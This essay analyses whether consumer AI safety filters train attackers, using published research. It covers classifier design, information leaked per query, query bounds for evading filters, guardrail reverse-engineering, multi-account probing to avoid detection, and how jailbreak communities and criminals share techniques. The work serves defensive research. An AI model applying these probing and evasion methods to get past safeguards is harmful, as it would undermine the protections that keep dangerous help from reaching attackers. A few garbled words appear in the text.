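# Whether consumer AI safety filters teach attackers to defeat the same defences where the stakes are high

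## The filters, the ways around them, and the argument in five steps

A safety filter is any automated layer that stops an AI system from giving harmful help, such as help with making a chemical weapon or attacking a computer network. Companies such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, run safety filters on their public products. Most users rarely trigger these filters, but some try to get past them out of curiosity, for research or to commit a crime. They look for a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model to do what its safety filters are meant to prevent. These people usually have only black-box access, meaning they can send requests and see replies but not the system's inner workings.

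The worry is that attackers can practise on consumer products. Someone whom a chatbot has refused a thousand times may have learnt where its filter is weak, and may later use that knowledge against a similar filter that guards something more dangerous. But the company has also seen those attempts and can learn from them.

### Refusal behaviour and safety classifiers

Safety filters come in two main forms. The first is refusal behaviour, the model's trained tendency to decline harmful requests. Anthropic, for instance, trains Claude to turn down questions about producing biological or chemical weapons. This training works much better in some models than in others. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

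A safety classifier is a separate AI system that reads requests, answers or both, and blocks those it scores as harmful. An input classifier reads the request before the model replies. An output classifier reads the answer while the model is producing it, and can cut it off partway. An exchange classifier reads the answer together with the request, because an answer can look innocent alone but plainly harmful beside the request that led to it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's improved system, which uses an exchange classifier.

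Companies combine these layers. OpenAI, for example, uses trained refusals, classifiers and offline detection, which searches for misuse after the event. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured what each layer added, using a sample of prompts from people paid to attack an Anthropic system. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, was about 16% for a model with no refusal training and about 14% with that training. An input classifier reduced it to 2%, and input and output classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%, so the classifiers accounted for most of the reduction on these prompts. The rates start low probably because many attackers had watered down their questions to get them past the classifiers.

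### The threshold, and what it costs

A classifier gives each exchange a score, *s*, and the system blocks the exchange if *s* is above a threshold, *t*, chosen by the company. Lowering *t* catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones (false positives). Raising it blocks fewer harmless requests but lets more harmful ones through (false negatives). Only a classifier that scored every harmful request above every harmless one could avoid both errors, and in some subjects even people find it hard to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of making a live vaccine, which requires growing the pathogen that the vaccine is supposed to protect against.

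The company sets a limit on false alarms and gets as much protection as it can within that limit. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for their input and output classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within certain limits. One limit was that the whole system's rate of wrong refusals on the longer conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, could be at most 0.5 percentage points higher than the unguarded model's. An earlier prototype without a tight limit was very hard to break, but it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's consumer site.

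Some false alarms are deliberate. Classifiers block a band of probably harmless requests, called the safety margin, to miss fewer harmful ones. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made this margin much wider for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, than for any earlier launch. Many flagged requests to Fable 5 go to a less capable model instead of being refused, an arrangement called fallback. The boundary can also change. In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the range of requests its biology classifier flags, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. An attacker who had mapped the old boundary would have had to remap part of it.

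### How Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's safety classifiers are the best documented, and the way the company makes them determines how fast a defender can respond to a new attack. The company starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language for which kinds of content the classifier should allow and which it should block. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but blocking recipes for mustard gas. Listing the permitted content matters as much as listing the forbidden content, because without it the classifier blocks too much.

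A language model without refusal training then writes many requests covering all these categories, along with harmful and harmless answers to each. The researchers create more examples by translating these, rephrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also have a model invent new attacks. They add harmless requests from contractors so that the training data includes ordinary ones too. Finally, they train an existing language model further on the labelled examples until it can tell harmful text from harmless text.

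The output classifier has a harder task than the input classifier because it must assess an answer before it is complete. After each token (a word or piece of a word), it estimates the probability that the whole answer will be harmful, given only the tokens so far. Training penalises each estimate for its distance from the final label, which is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if not. The system stops the answer at the first token where the estimate passes the threshold. It cannot undo a stop, so one mistakenly high estimate is enough to cut off a harmless answer. Sharma and colleagues therefore gradually shifted the training from the current estimate to the highest estimate so far, which determines whether the user sees the rest.

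The first published test of a version of the classifiers fit for everyday use concerned chemical weapons. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without the classifiers, 86% succeeded; with them, 4.4% did. The classifiers required 23.7% more computation and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That increase was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, but at the same rate a million conversations would include about 3,800 extra refusals.

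That result is from early 2025 and is now dated. It also leaves open the main question here. The test set included attacks built with techniques missing from the training data, so the classifiers had learnt more than a list of known attacks. But the researchers fixed the prompts in advance, so the test didn't include people who could change their prompts after a refusal. When Anthropic opened a version to the public for a week that February, one entry turned out to be a universal jailbreak.

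### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. Sharma and colleagues require it to draw detailed and specific answers to the "vast majority" of queries in a subject. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour and little else. Anthropic calls an even milder case a minor jailbreak, in which the attacker gets past the classifier but only into the safety margin, and so gets help that was probably harmless anyway. Many screenshots of a "broken" filter may show only a minor jailbreak.

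Breadth matters because serious harm usually takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues use a rough model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. If only detailed answers count, the chance of getting one at all ten steps of a ten-step process is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak removes that protection. Sharma and colleagues offer the model only as an illustration, and it assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, which real steps are not.

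No existing filter stops every attack. Anthropic calls full robustness "probably impossible", and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has found weaknesses in every system it has examined. Filters do raise the cost of an attack. The research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models for chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and the estimates varied more than a hundredfold (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. The question about public exposure is therefore how far it lowers that cost for the next attacker.

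### The argument in five premises

The case that consumer filters train attackers needs five claims.

1. *A deployed filter informs those who probe it.* Every reply has some leakage, meaning information about the filter, measured in bits, that the reply gives to the person probing it. Anthropic seems to take this seriously. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page, states that the company charges for certain refusals in order to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The premise is false if replies give away so little that no attacker could afford enough of them, or if attackers cannot tell from a reply what the filter did.

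2. *What they learn accumulates and spreads.* A lesson has to outlast the session in which someone learnt it, and for the larger worry it has to reach other people. If the skilled keep their methods to themselves and everyone else starts from nothing, or if companies close accounts before their owners have learnt much, a million probes amount to a million separate beginnings.

3. *It transfers to other systems.* Transfer is the success of a technique on a system other than the one on which it was found. There would be none if each filter had its own peculiar gaps. One early finding points that way: among the successful attacks on Anthropic's prototype, Sharma and colleagues saw none of the established universal jailbreaks that work on models without classifiers. But going from no classifier to a classifier is a bigger jump than going from one classifier to a similar one, and the second jump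 is the one the argument needs.

4. *It survives until the stakes are high.* A jailbreak can stop working because the company improves its classifiers, because somebody else finds and reports it, or because it fails on the next model; the essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* lists all three. OpenAI retests new models against the jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing, which should shorten the life of any technique the company knows about. If nearly every useful technique becomes known before a dangerous enough model arrives, this premise fails. It holds if attackers can keep good ones hidden.

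5. *Attackers gain more from exposure than defenders do.* This fails if companies learn enough from the same traffic to repair filters faster than attackers find new gaps. For ordinary software, Anthropic cites the security community's long-held view that defenders gain more than attackers when researchers responsibly disclose a flaw. Whether that holds for filters is less clear, and the company itself has noted that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

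If any of the first four claims is false in a given setting, the argument fails there. The fifth compares what attackers learn with what the company learns. A company could accept that attackers learn lasting and portable lessons from its public filter and still think the exposure worthwhile because it learns more than they do. All five claims are matters of degree. For example, some leakage is certain, because anyone who sees a filter block one request and allow another learns that it treats them differently.

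If all five steps hold to a serious degree, the natural response is to give attackers less to practise on. One way is tiered access, which gives vetted users a more capable or less filtered system than the public gets. Another is a withheld defence, which is a filter, a monitor or some detail of either that the company keeps from the public.

### Three meanings of "high-stakes setting"

A high-stakes setting is a use in which one successful jailbreak could cause severe harm. The phrase covers three situations, and the premises are not equally important in each.

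The high-stakes target can be a later, more capable model with similar filters. In September 2026 OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its risk framework, the first of its models to do so. An attacker who had practised on GPT-5.6 Sol would have met the same kinds of layers on Astra, but with newer training behind them. In this case the argument depends mostly on the premise that what attackers learn on one model still works on the next, and filters can change a lot in a short time. For certain kinds of malicious request, UK AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart.

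The phrase can also mean a dangerous subject on the same model. In this case the attacker's techniques don't have to work on a different model, and the attacker can move from harmless mischief to weapons in an afternoon. But companies do not guard all subjects equally. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a researcher from UK AISI describes a "pretty dramatic difference" between the requests on which companies have concentrated their defences and others, which take the testers about ten minutes. A classifier trained on rules about chemical weapons is not trained to detect abusive language, so someone who practises by coaxing a chatbot into abuse may be practising only against the model's refusal behaviour and learning nothing about the classifier that guards the weapons questions.

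The last possibility is another organisation's system built on the same filter. Businebuilders can use Claude models, with the same classifiers, through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A jailbreak would almost certainly transfer, since an attacker can practise on a cheap consumer account against the same filter that protects, say, a bank's internal assistant. Whether every copy is repaired at the same time matters more. When Anthropic updated its biology classifier in August 2026, its own apps and developer platform received the new version first, and the other companies' clouds were to follow. The delay did little harm because the update mostly let more harmless requests through. But if a repair for a serious jailbreak were released in the same order, the technique would still work on the other clouds after it had stopped working on Anthropic's own systems.

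## What a filter reveals each time it answers

The first premise is that people who probe a deployed filter learn about it from its replies. How much this matters depends on how much each reply reveals and how many replies an attacker needs, and researchers have quantified both.

### The signals

A reply shows whether the system answered the request, and most services reveal more. The reply can also show which layer blocked the request and why, how long the system took, a numerical score, and some of the model's reasoning. Companies also publish lists of the categories they block, and anyone can download certain filter models and study them offline.

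Developers see the most because they send requests through an API, which connects their own programs to the model. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, when a safety classifier blocks a request to a recent Claude model, the response includes a refusal label and usually a category and a one-sentence explanation. The five categories are cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and everything else. If a fallback model answers instead, the response also includes that model's name and a record of the failed attempt. An older guide, *Handle streaming refusals*, describes only a refusal label with no message, so Anthropic now discloses much more than it did for the first Claude 4 models.

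The label alone does not show whether the model or a classifier refused a request. According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, both kinds of refusal carry the same label, but developers can use the category to tell which classifier was responsible for a block. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes separate codes for blocked prompts and blocked answers in Gemini models.

When the model itself refuses, its wording may give a reason. *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, a 2026 study of how models phrase refusals, collected 144 bare refusals from the older GPT-4o, and 72% of them were identical. Newer models vary their wording more and explain their refusals, which may tell a user what triggered the refusal. OpenAI's help page *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* also suggests that users whose permitted requests fail try again with a narrower scope,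 though it warns that new wording does not change whether a request is allowed.

A delayed answer can act as a third result, between "allowed" and "blocked". OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that the company may hold back an answer while it runs extra checks on a user who may be breaking its rules. A user who gets the answer after an unusual delay can guess that something in the request looked suspicious. The guess may be wrong, since servers can be slow for many other reasons.

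Scores are more informative than verdicts because they show how close a request came to the threshold. For each of four kinds of harm, Google can return a probability score and a severity score between 0 and 1. OpenAI offers developers a free moderation model that gives a score for each category of harm, according to its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). Developers can also request scores for both the prompt and the answer along with an ordinary reply. But these are general content filters. Google's are off by default in recent models, and OpenAI's moderation model is meant to help developers protect their own products. An attacker can probably learn little from the scores about the classifiers that screen questions about weapons.

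Anthropic shows developers a summary of a model's reasoning and blocks attempts to extract more. Its pricing also reveals how accurate some of its classifiers are. The company charges for blocked requests in three of its five categories and says it measures few false positives in those three. Anyone can therefore infer that the biology classifier rarely blocks harmless requests, and that the cyber classifier, whose early blocks are free, probably does so more often.

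An attacker can study a downloadable filter directly, with no company watching and no limit on queries. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, a 2026 paper on spotting attacks, distinguishes such filters from closed models, which an attacker can reach only by transferring attacks developed on other models. Keeping secret which filter a product uses doesn't help much either. *Peering Behind the Shield* (2025) showed that an outsider could tell which of four known filter models was protecting an AI agent.

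### How many queries an attacker needs

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, set out to calculate the smallest number of queries with which any attacker could succeed. Their formula has five parts:

- *T* is what the attacker wants to find out, such as whether a certain kind of request gets through.
- *Z* is everything the attacker can observe in one reply.
- *I*(*Z*;*T*) is the mutual information between the two, which is the average number of bits by which seeing *Z* reduces the attacker's uncertainty about *T*. This is the leakage. One bit is the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely.
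- *ε* is the chance of failure that the attacker will accept.
- *N*min is the smallest number of queries that brings the chance of failure down to *ε*.

The bound is then

*N*min ≥ log₂(1/*ε*) / *I*(*Z*;*T*)

The number of queries an attacker needs depends much more on how much the filter leaks per query than on how reliably the attack must succeed. If a company halves the leakage, for instance by hiding some verdicts from users, the attacker needs twice as many queries. The same doubling is enough to cut the attacker's chance of failure a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%.

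Kaneko and Baldwin present the formula as valid for any *T*, but that is too strong. Suppose *T* is a single yes or no and one reply settles it. One query is then enough, yet the formula demands seven for a 1% chance of failure. The formula is safe when *T* has many possible values. For *K* equally likely values, they derive a more careful version from a standard result called Fano's inequality:

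*N*min ≥ ((1 − *ε*) log₂ *K* − 1) / *I*(*Z*;*T*)

For a yes/no question with noisy replies, the simpler formula is better read as a rule of thumb.

The researchers tested the idea on seven language models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. The attacks were jailbreaks, attempts to extract the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model, and attempts to recover text that the researchers had made the model forget. The attacker saw the answer alone, the answer with the model's reasoning, the answer with its logits (the numbers from which a model calculates the probability of each possible next token), or all three. In each case, the researchers estimated the leakage and counted the queries until the attack succeeded, up to 2,000.

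When attackers adapted each query to the previous replies, the number of queries they needed fell in almost exact inverse proportion to the information leaked. The theory predicts a slope of −1 on logarithmic scales, and the average slopes for the seven models were between −0.97 and −1.03. When attackers only reworded a request repeatedly, the slopes were between −0.32 and 0.26, so the extra information helped them little.

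Kaneko and Baldwin conclude that showing reasoning or logits leaks about 0.5 more bits per query and cuts the median jailbreak from thousands of queries to tens. Elsewhere they give figures of about a thousand queries with answers alone, about a hundred with logits, and a few dozen with full reasoning. A thousand fits better than "thousands" with their limit of 2,000. Half a bit can make this much difference only if the answers alone leak very little. If a thousand queries become thirty, the inverse law implies that each answer alone leaked about 0.015 bits.

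These numbers do not apply directly to well-defended products. The OLMo 2 and Llama 4 models presumably relied on refusal behaviour, with no safety classifier in front of them. In addition, a jailbreak counted as successful if OpenAI's moderation model flagged the answer as harmful, and such an answer is much easier to get than detailed help with a weapon.

### A worked example

Suppose an attacker needs to find the right one of 1,048,576 (2^20) equally likely possibilities, which takes 20 bits of information. A yes/no verdict from the filter carries at most 1 bit, and it carries a full bit only if the filter is equally likely to block or answer. The attacker therefore needs at least 20 verdicts to identify the right possibility with certainty.

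Now suppose the filter blocks only 1% of the attacker's probes. If a filter blocks a share *p* of probes, the average information in a verdict is at most

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.01, a verdict carries about 0.08 bits on average. A block carries 6.6 bits because it is unexpected, but only about one probe in a hundred is blocked. The other 99 verdicts are expected, so each carries about 0.014 bits. At this average rate, an attacker needs at least about 250 probes to learn 20 bits. Accepting a 1% chance of error lowers the minimum only slightly, from 20 probes to 19 in the first case and from 248 to 233 in the second.

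The minimum number of probes falls slightly if the filter also states why it blocked a request. If blocks were spread evenly over five categories, a verdict that names the category would carry up to 0.10 bits, and the minimum would fall to about 190 probes. But an attacker who asks only about pathogens already expects the biology label and learns almost nothing from seeing it.

All these figures are lower bounds, and real attacks may need far more. An attacker gets a full bit from a verdict only if the probe splits the remaining possibilities in half, which is hard to do without knowing what the possibilities are. Many probes repeat what earlier ones showed. Models also answer with some randomness, so a request may fail once and succeed the next time. The 20 bits are only an illustration, and a universal jailbreak against a strong classifier might take many more. Even an attacker who knows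 exactly where the boundary lies has to find a request that falls on the permitted side and gets a useful harmful answer.

### What theorists proved about simpler filters

Researchers studied this problem for spam filters long before chatbots. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) considered a spammer who can send any message to a test account and see whether the filter blocks it. The filter blocks the spammer's ideal message, so the spammer looks for the most similar message that it allows. They asked how fast the number of test messages needed grows with the number of features the filter examines, such as words. The search may be practical if the growth is polynomial, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the number of features, but it soon becomes infeasible if the growth is exponential.

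"Adversarial Learning" (Lowd and Meek, 2005) proved that a polynomial number of queries is enough to defeat linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each feature and block the message if the total passes a threshold. If the features are continuous quantities, the spammer can get as close as they like to the best message, the one that gets through with the least alteration. Words are harder because each is either present or absent. Even deciding whether a given word can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, meaning that it belongs to a class of problems with no known fast general solution. The spammer can still find a message that needs at most twice as many changes as the best one. Filters made of arbitrary logical rules offer no such guarantee, since the best message may be an isolated exception that the spammer could find only by luck or exhaustive search.

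Lowd and Meek also trained two spam filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and simulated attacks on them. The median attack took from about 9,000 to 261,000 queries, depending on the filter and the list of words the attacker could change, and the worst case took about 6.5 million. The attack never started in 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other.

Those query counts are far above the information-theoretic minimum. In the case that needed the fewest queries, the attacker had a list of 1,000 words and typically changed 12. Specifying 12 words out of 1,000 takes about 91 bits, so in principle 91 perfectly chosen yes/no questions could identify them. The median attack used about 9,000. Part of the gap comes from the method, which Lowd and Meek designed to be easy to analyse. They expected a spammer with some knowledge of the subject to need far fewer queries.

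*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to filters whose blocked or allowed region is convex. A region is convex if a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a disc but not a crescent. Linear classifiers are a special case. The main result was that an attacker can find a nearly optimal way past such a filter without reconstructing its boundary. Reconstruction can take exponentially many queries, so evading a filter may be far easier than copying it.

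The number of queries an attacker needs depends heavily on which region is convex and how the attacker measures change. Suppose a filter has 100 features and the attacker wants to come within 10% of the smallest change that gets through. If the blocked region is convex and the attacker adds up the changes to each feature, about 1,400 queries are enough, even if the attacker at first knows the smallest change only to within a factor of 1,000. If the attacker uses straight-line distance instead, the worst case takes at least 10³⁷ queries. If the allowed region is convex, the number of queries the method needs grows roughly with the fifth power of the number of features, which for 100 features means something like ten billion.

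None of these proofs covers the filters on today's chatbots. A safety classifier built from a language model is not linear, and there is no reason to expect either of its regions to be convex. The proofs also assume that the filter replies consistently and does not change during the attack. Assuming an unchanging filter is sometimes realistic, since Google does not update its configurable filters for a model version it has already released. But as Nelson and colleagues point out, a real attacker may not know which features the filter uses, and can test only real messages instead of any combination of features.

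Experiments on commercial systems suggest that probing can work without such guarantees. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) copied the decision rules of the filters on ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 with a matching rate above 0.92, for less than $85 in API fees. An attacker with a copy still has to find a jailbreak, and the copy may match the original on most requests but be wrong about the few that matter to the attacker. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (February 2026) reported that automated search with only black-box access had succeeded against safety classifiers deployed by two AI companies.

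### What scale adds

The first premise therefore holds for at least some deployed filters. Attackers can tell what the filter did, and some can get enough replies to use that information. The company's main protection at this stage is that a long series of probes is easy to notice. *Mirage* (2026) makes this argument about a different leak, in the timing of replies from servers that reuse earlier computations. Each probe reveals a few bits at most, so an attacker has to send many, and the company can detect the attacker from the pattern.

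If a developer's traffic repeatedly reaches a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it cuts off access to the model. For cybersecurity, it may temporarily withdraw access once suspicious activity passes a set threshold. OpenAI asks developers to give each of their users a stable identifier so that it can block one person instead of a whole organisation.

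Using many accounts weakens this protection. Ten probes from each of 25 accounts can yield as much information as 250 from one, if someone pools the results. OpenAI's blocks also work only if a blocked user cannot return under a new name, and the company asks developers to prevent that in their own products.

Classifiers also block some harmless requests from ordinary users, so a few blocks do not identify an attacker. In the worked example, 250 probes at a 1% block rate would produce only two or three blocks, and a biologist could easily cause that many through honest work. A company that looks only at how often it blocks each account would probably miss such an attacker. It would have to look at what the account's requests have in common, including the ones it allowed.

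False alarms also limit how expensive a company can make probing. If Anthropic also charged for the cyber requests that it blocks before any output, honest users would probably pay for more requests blocked by mistake. All blocked requests do count towards an account's rate limit, which slows down a single account but not a group of them.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that participants in one large competition found more than 60,000 exploits against 19 AI systems in public use. It also reports that developers have greatly increased the effort needed to break their defences. That extra effort deters a lone attacker more than a large group whose members can divide the work and share what they find.

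## How users and criminals collect and share ways around filters

The second premise is that what people learn by probing a filter outlasts the session and reaches other people. Many people probe filters. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 British adults who were using a chatbot at least once a week in mid-2024. About a quarter had tried to get an answer the chatbot had refused to give, and half of those had tried more than once. Most of the sample had never met a refusal. Among those who had, about two-thirds tried to get round it.

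Their reasons were split almost evenly among entertainment, curiosity about the chatbot's limits and wanting the information itself. One respondent was writing a book with a gory scene, and another thought the chatbot had misread a harmless request. The survey counts any attempt, however weak, and the results do not show how many worked or how many people told anyone else about them.

Far fewer people work seriously at getting around filters. Hobbyists do it for fun and reputation, and usually post what they find. Academic researchers publish attacks as papers. Paid testers report to the company that hired them or to a bounty programme. Criminals want either the harmful output or something they can sell.

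### The public collections of 2023

JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024, was an early place to share jailbreak prompts. According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), users uploaded prompts, which the site listed after a brief check. Logged-in users voted for prompts that worked and against those that failed, and they could change their votes later. The ranking therefore showed roughly which prompts still worked, so newcomers could start with the top ones without first probing the filters themselves.

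*Do Anything Now*, by Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), is the largest study of this period. They gathered 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six servers on the chat platform Discord, three websites and two public datasets. They counted 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mostly relying on labels that users had given them. Three people relabelled a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly.

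Most sharers were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 632 posted only one. But 28 accounts kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days, posting nine each on average. The most active account posted 36 over 250 days and quickly adapted them to newer models. If any sharers were becoming more skilled, it was probably the people behind these 28 accounts, about 3% of the total.

Shen and colleagues also report 131 "jailbreak communities", which are clusters of similar prompts, not groups of people. They counted the character edits separating each pair of prompts, linked the pairs that were similar enough, and used an algorithm to find the clusters. About 91% of the clusters had fewer than nine prompts. These small clusters typically came from two accounts and circulated for 42 days, while the 11 larger ones involved 24 accounts and circulated for 208 days on average. The larger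 clusters probably lasted longer and involved more accounts because people copy and adapt prompts that work and forget those that don't.

Jailbreaks usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the websites about 23 days later. One cluster took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its users had asked each other not to post the prompts publicly in case the company noticed. Some users therefore already understood in 2023 that a jailbreak stops working sooner once it is publicized.

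They were right to worry. Shen and colleagues took 55 prompts from the larger clusters and tried them with 390 forbidden questions on three versions of GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free ChatGPT:

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Average of the 55 jailbreaks | Best of the 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41% | 69% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41% | 67% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 42% | 10% | 48% |

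The high figures without a jailbreak come from questions the model tended to answer, such as requests for legal or financial advice. The March version answered 5% of the questions about illegal activity without a jailbreak and 52% with one.

Public jailbreaks worked for months, and then one update disabled most of them. The November version refused even simple sums when they came with one of the old prompts, so OpenAI had probably taught some part of the system to recognise the prompts themselves. This defence was easy to get around by altering the prompts. Altered versions of the best prompt brought its success rate back up to 86%, and it usually took fewer than ten attempts to find an altered version that beat a prompt's earlier rate. Some prompts from the smaller clusters also still worked after the update, one of them 87% of the time. The update had made the published prompts much less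 useful, but anyone who understood why they had worked could make new ones.

### Sharing since 2023

If ordinary users were learning much from one another, their jailbreak attempts should have become more elaborate over time. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) looked for this trend in 2.2 million conversations, including some from events at the hacker conference DEF CON. It compared the length, vocabulary, predictability and other features of jailbreak attempts with those of ordinary chats. The differences were mostly negligible, and the attempts did not get more complex over time, while the chatbots' replies became less toxic after mid-2023. Creo and colleagues conclude that users are "stuck" at a certain level.

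The measure is too rough to give that conclusion much support. It counts a conversation as a successful jailbreak if software rates both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies as toxic, so it would include an exchange of insults but miss a polite, detailed discussion of nerve gas. The trend over time also comes from a single collection of conversations. Shen and colleagues found that published jailbreaks were one and a half times as long as ordinary prompts and were getting longer. The two findings can both be true if most people who type something offensive at a chatbot have never looked up a jailbreak.

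Creo and colleagues acknowledge that users could exceed the ceiling if researchers published attacks more sophisticated than any users come up with and ordinary people copied them. Premise 2 requires only that a few users become skilled and that the rest can copy their attacks.

By 2025, copying prompts had become less effective, at least from public sources. For *PrompTrend* (2025), Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues collected 198 distinct prompts between January and May 2025, 43% of them from Discord, 31% from Reddit and the rest from the code-sharing site GitHub and security forums. They tried each prompt in 71 altered forms on nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. About 2% of the attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.6% on GPT-4.5 to 4.1% on Claude 4 Sonnet.

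That 2% is not directly comparable with the 69% from 2023, because many of the alterations probably spoiled prompts that would otherwise have worked. The paper's figures are also inconsistent, since another part gives success rates of 11% and 17% for two classes of prompt. Even a 2% rate means about 280 successes among the roughly 14,000 combinations of prompt and alteration for each model. A patient attacker with a script would have found a few that worked, unless the company closed the account first.

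Professional testers keep collections as well. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* reports how many jailbreaks in the security firm's catalogue worked on three successive Claude models: 130 on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Fable 5. The testers lost access to Fable 5 before they had finished. 0DIN sells testing tools and did the counting itself, but the fall is large enough to suggest that a collection can keep growing while most of its jailbreaks stop working on newer models.

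### Pliny the Liberator

The hacker who goes by Pliny the Liberator is known for announcing jailbreaks in public, often very soon after a model's launch. Shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, SecurityWeek reported Pliny's claim to have "liberated" it. The claim alone does not show how much Pliny had obtained, and given Fable 5's wide safety margin, the jailbreak may have been only minor. Someone would have to test the technique on a broad set of harmful questions and have experts grade the answers to show that it was universal.

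0DIN treats the jailbreak Pliny announced as the immediate cause of the US government order that took Fable 5 offline, but Anthropic attributes the order to a separate report by researchers at Amazon. 0DIN's own 11 successes are better evidence that Fable 5 could be jailbroken in some way, though they do not confirm what Pliny did.

In July 2026 Pliny reportedly changed approach, claiming to have a universal technique but holding it back for private disclosure. Outsiders cannot test a technique they have not seen, so the announcement is better evidence of Pliny's intentions than of how well any filter works. The two approaches still affect premise 2 very differently, because other attackers can learn from a public post as soon as the company does, but not from a report to the company that stays private.

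### What criminals do

Many criminals talk on open forums, though they have more reason than hobbyists to keep quiet. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied nearly 98,000 forum threads related to AI from November 2022 to December 2025, and later added threads up to 10 July 2026. They used software to sort the threads by topic and read more than 3,000 of the earlier ones closely.

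In 2023 and 2024, sellers on these forums advertised "Dark AI", chatbots supposedly stripped of their filters or retrained for crime. Many people asked for free access, but hardly anyone described using them for anything useful. When one widely publicised product closed, people who said they were its developers admitted that anyone could do as well with ChatGPT and a well-known jailbreak.

Forum members then turned to jailbreaking the mainstream models, which worked for a while. After late 2024 they complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually lasted from a few days to a week. In 2023 a good one had lasted for months. Members were still looking for jailbreaks in the first half of 2026, and the ones they shared had become more elaborate. Hughes and colleagues, who are generally critical of the AI industry, call this "compelling evidence" that filters make it harder for beginners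 to use AI for crime at scale.

Another possible reading is that people with working jailbreaks stopped posting them. The study covers only forums open to anyone, so it would miss invitation-only groups and private chats. Hughes and colleagues reply that useful techniques normally give rise to a trade in tools, guides and services, and they found little sign of one. This is a good answer for high-volume crime, where people make money by selling to each other, but a weaker one for a small group that wants one working jailbreak for an attack on a power grid and has no reason to sell it.

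Where a trade does exist, buyers can benefit from a jailbreak without learning how it works. In 2023 one forum seller was offering fake nude pictures of real women for a dollar each, and buyers needed no skill to get them. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the prices of such services to measure how well filters work, since a better filter should raise those prices.

Reports by AI companies and security firms can include details missing from forums because the companies see the actual requests. However, they cannot see what people do with models running outside the companies' own systems. Hughes and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that cyber-espionage groups used the company's coding assistant mainly to run common open-source hacking tools at greater scale. They also cite a critic who thought the attacks failed too often to make much difference, and they warn that security vendors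 gain from presenting a few experiments as a major trend.

### The objection from open models

Many criminals may not need to get past a filter at all, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, and other people have already removed the refusals from thousands of them. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) traced which models and datasets the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, came from. They identified 11,598 "uncensored" models this way, and all 84 that they checked by hand lacked safeguards. They also found 32 listings about these models on three underground forums, where experienced members were teaching newcomers to build cheap versions of the "Dark AI" products.

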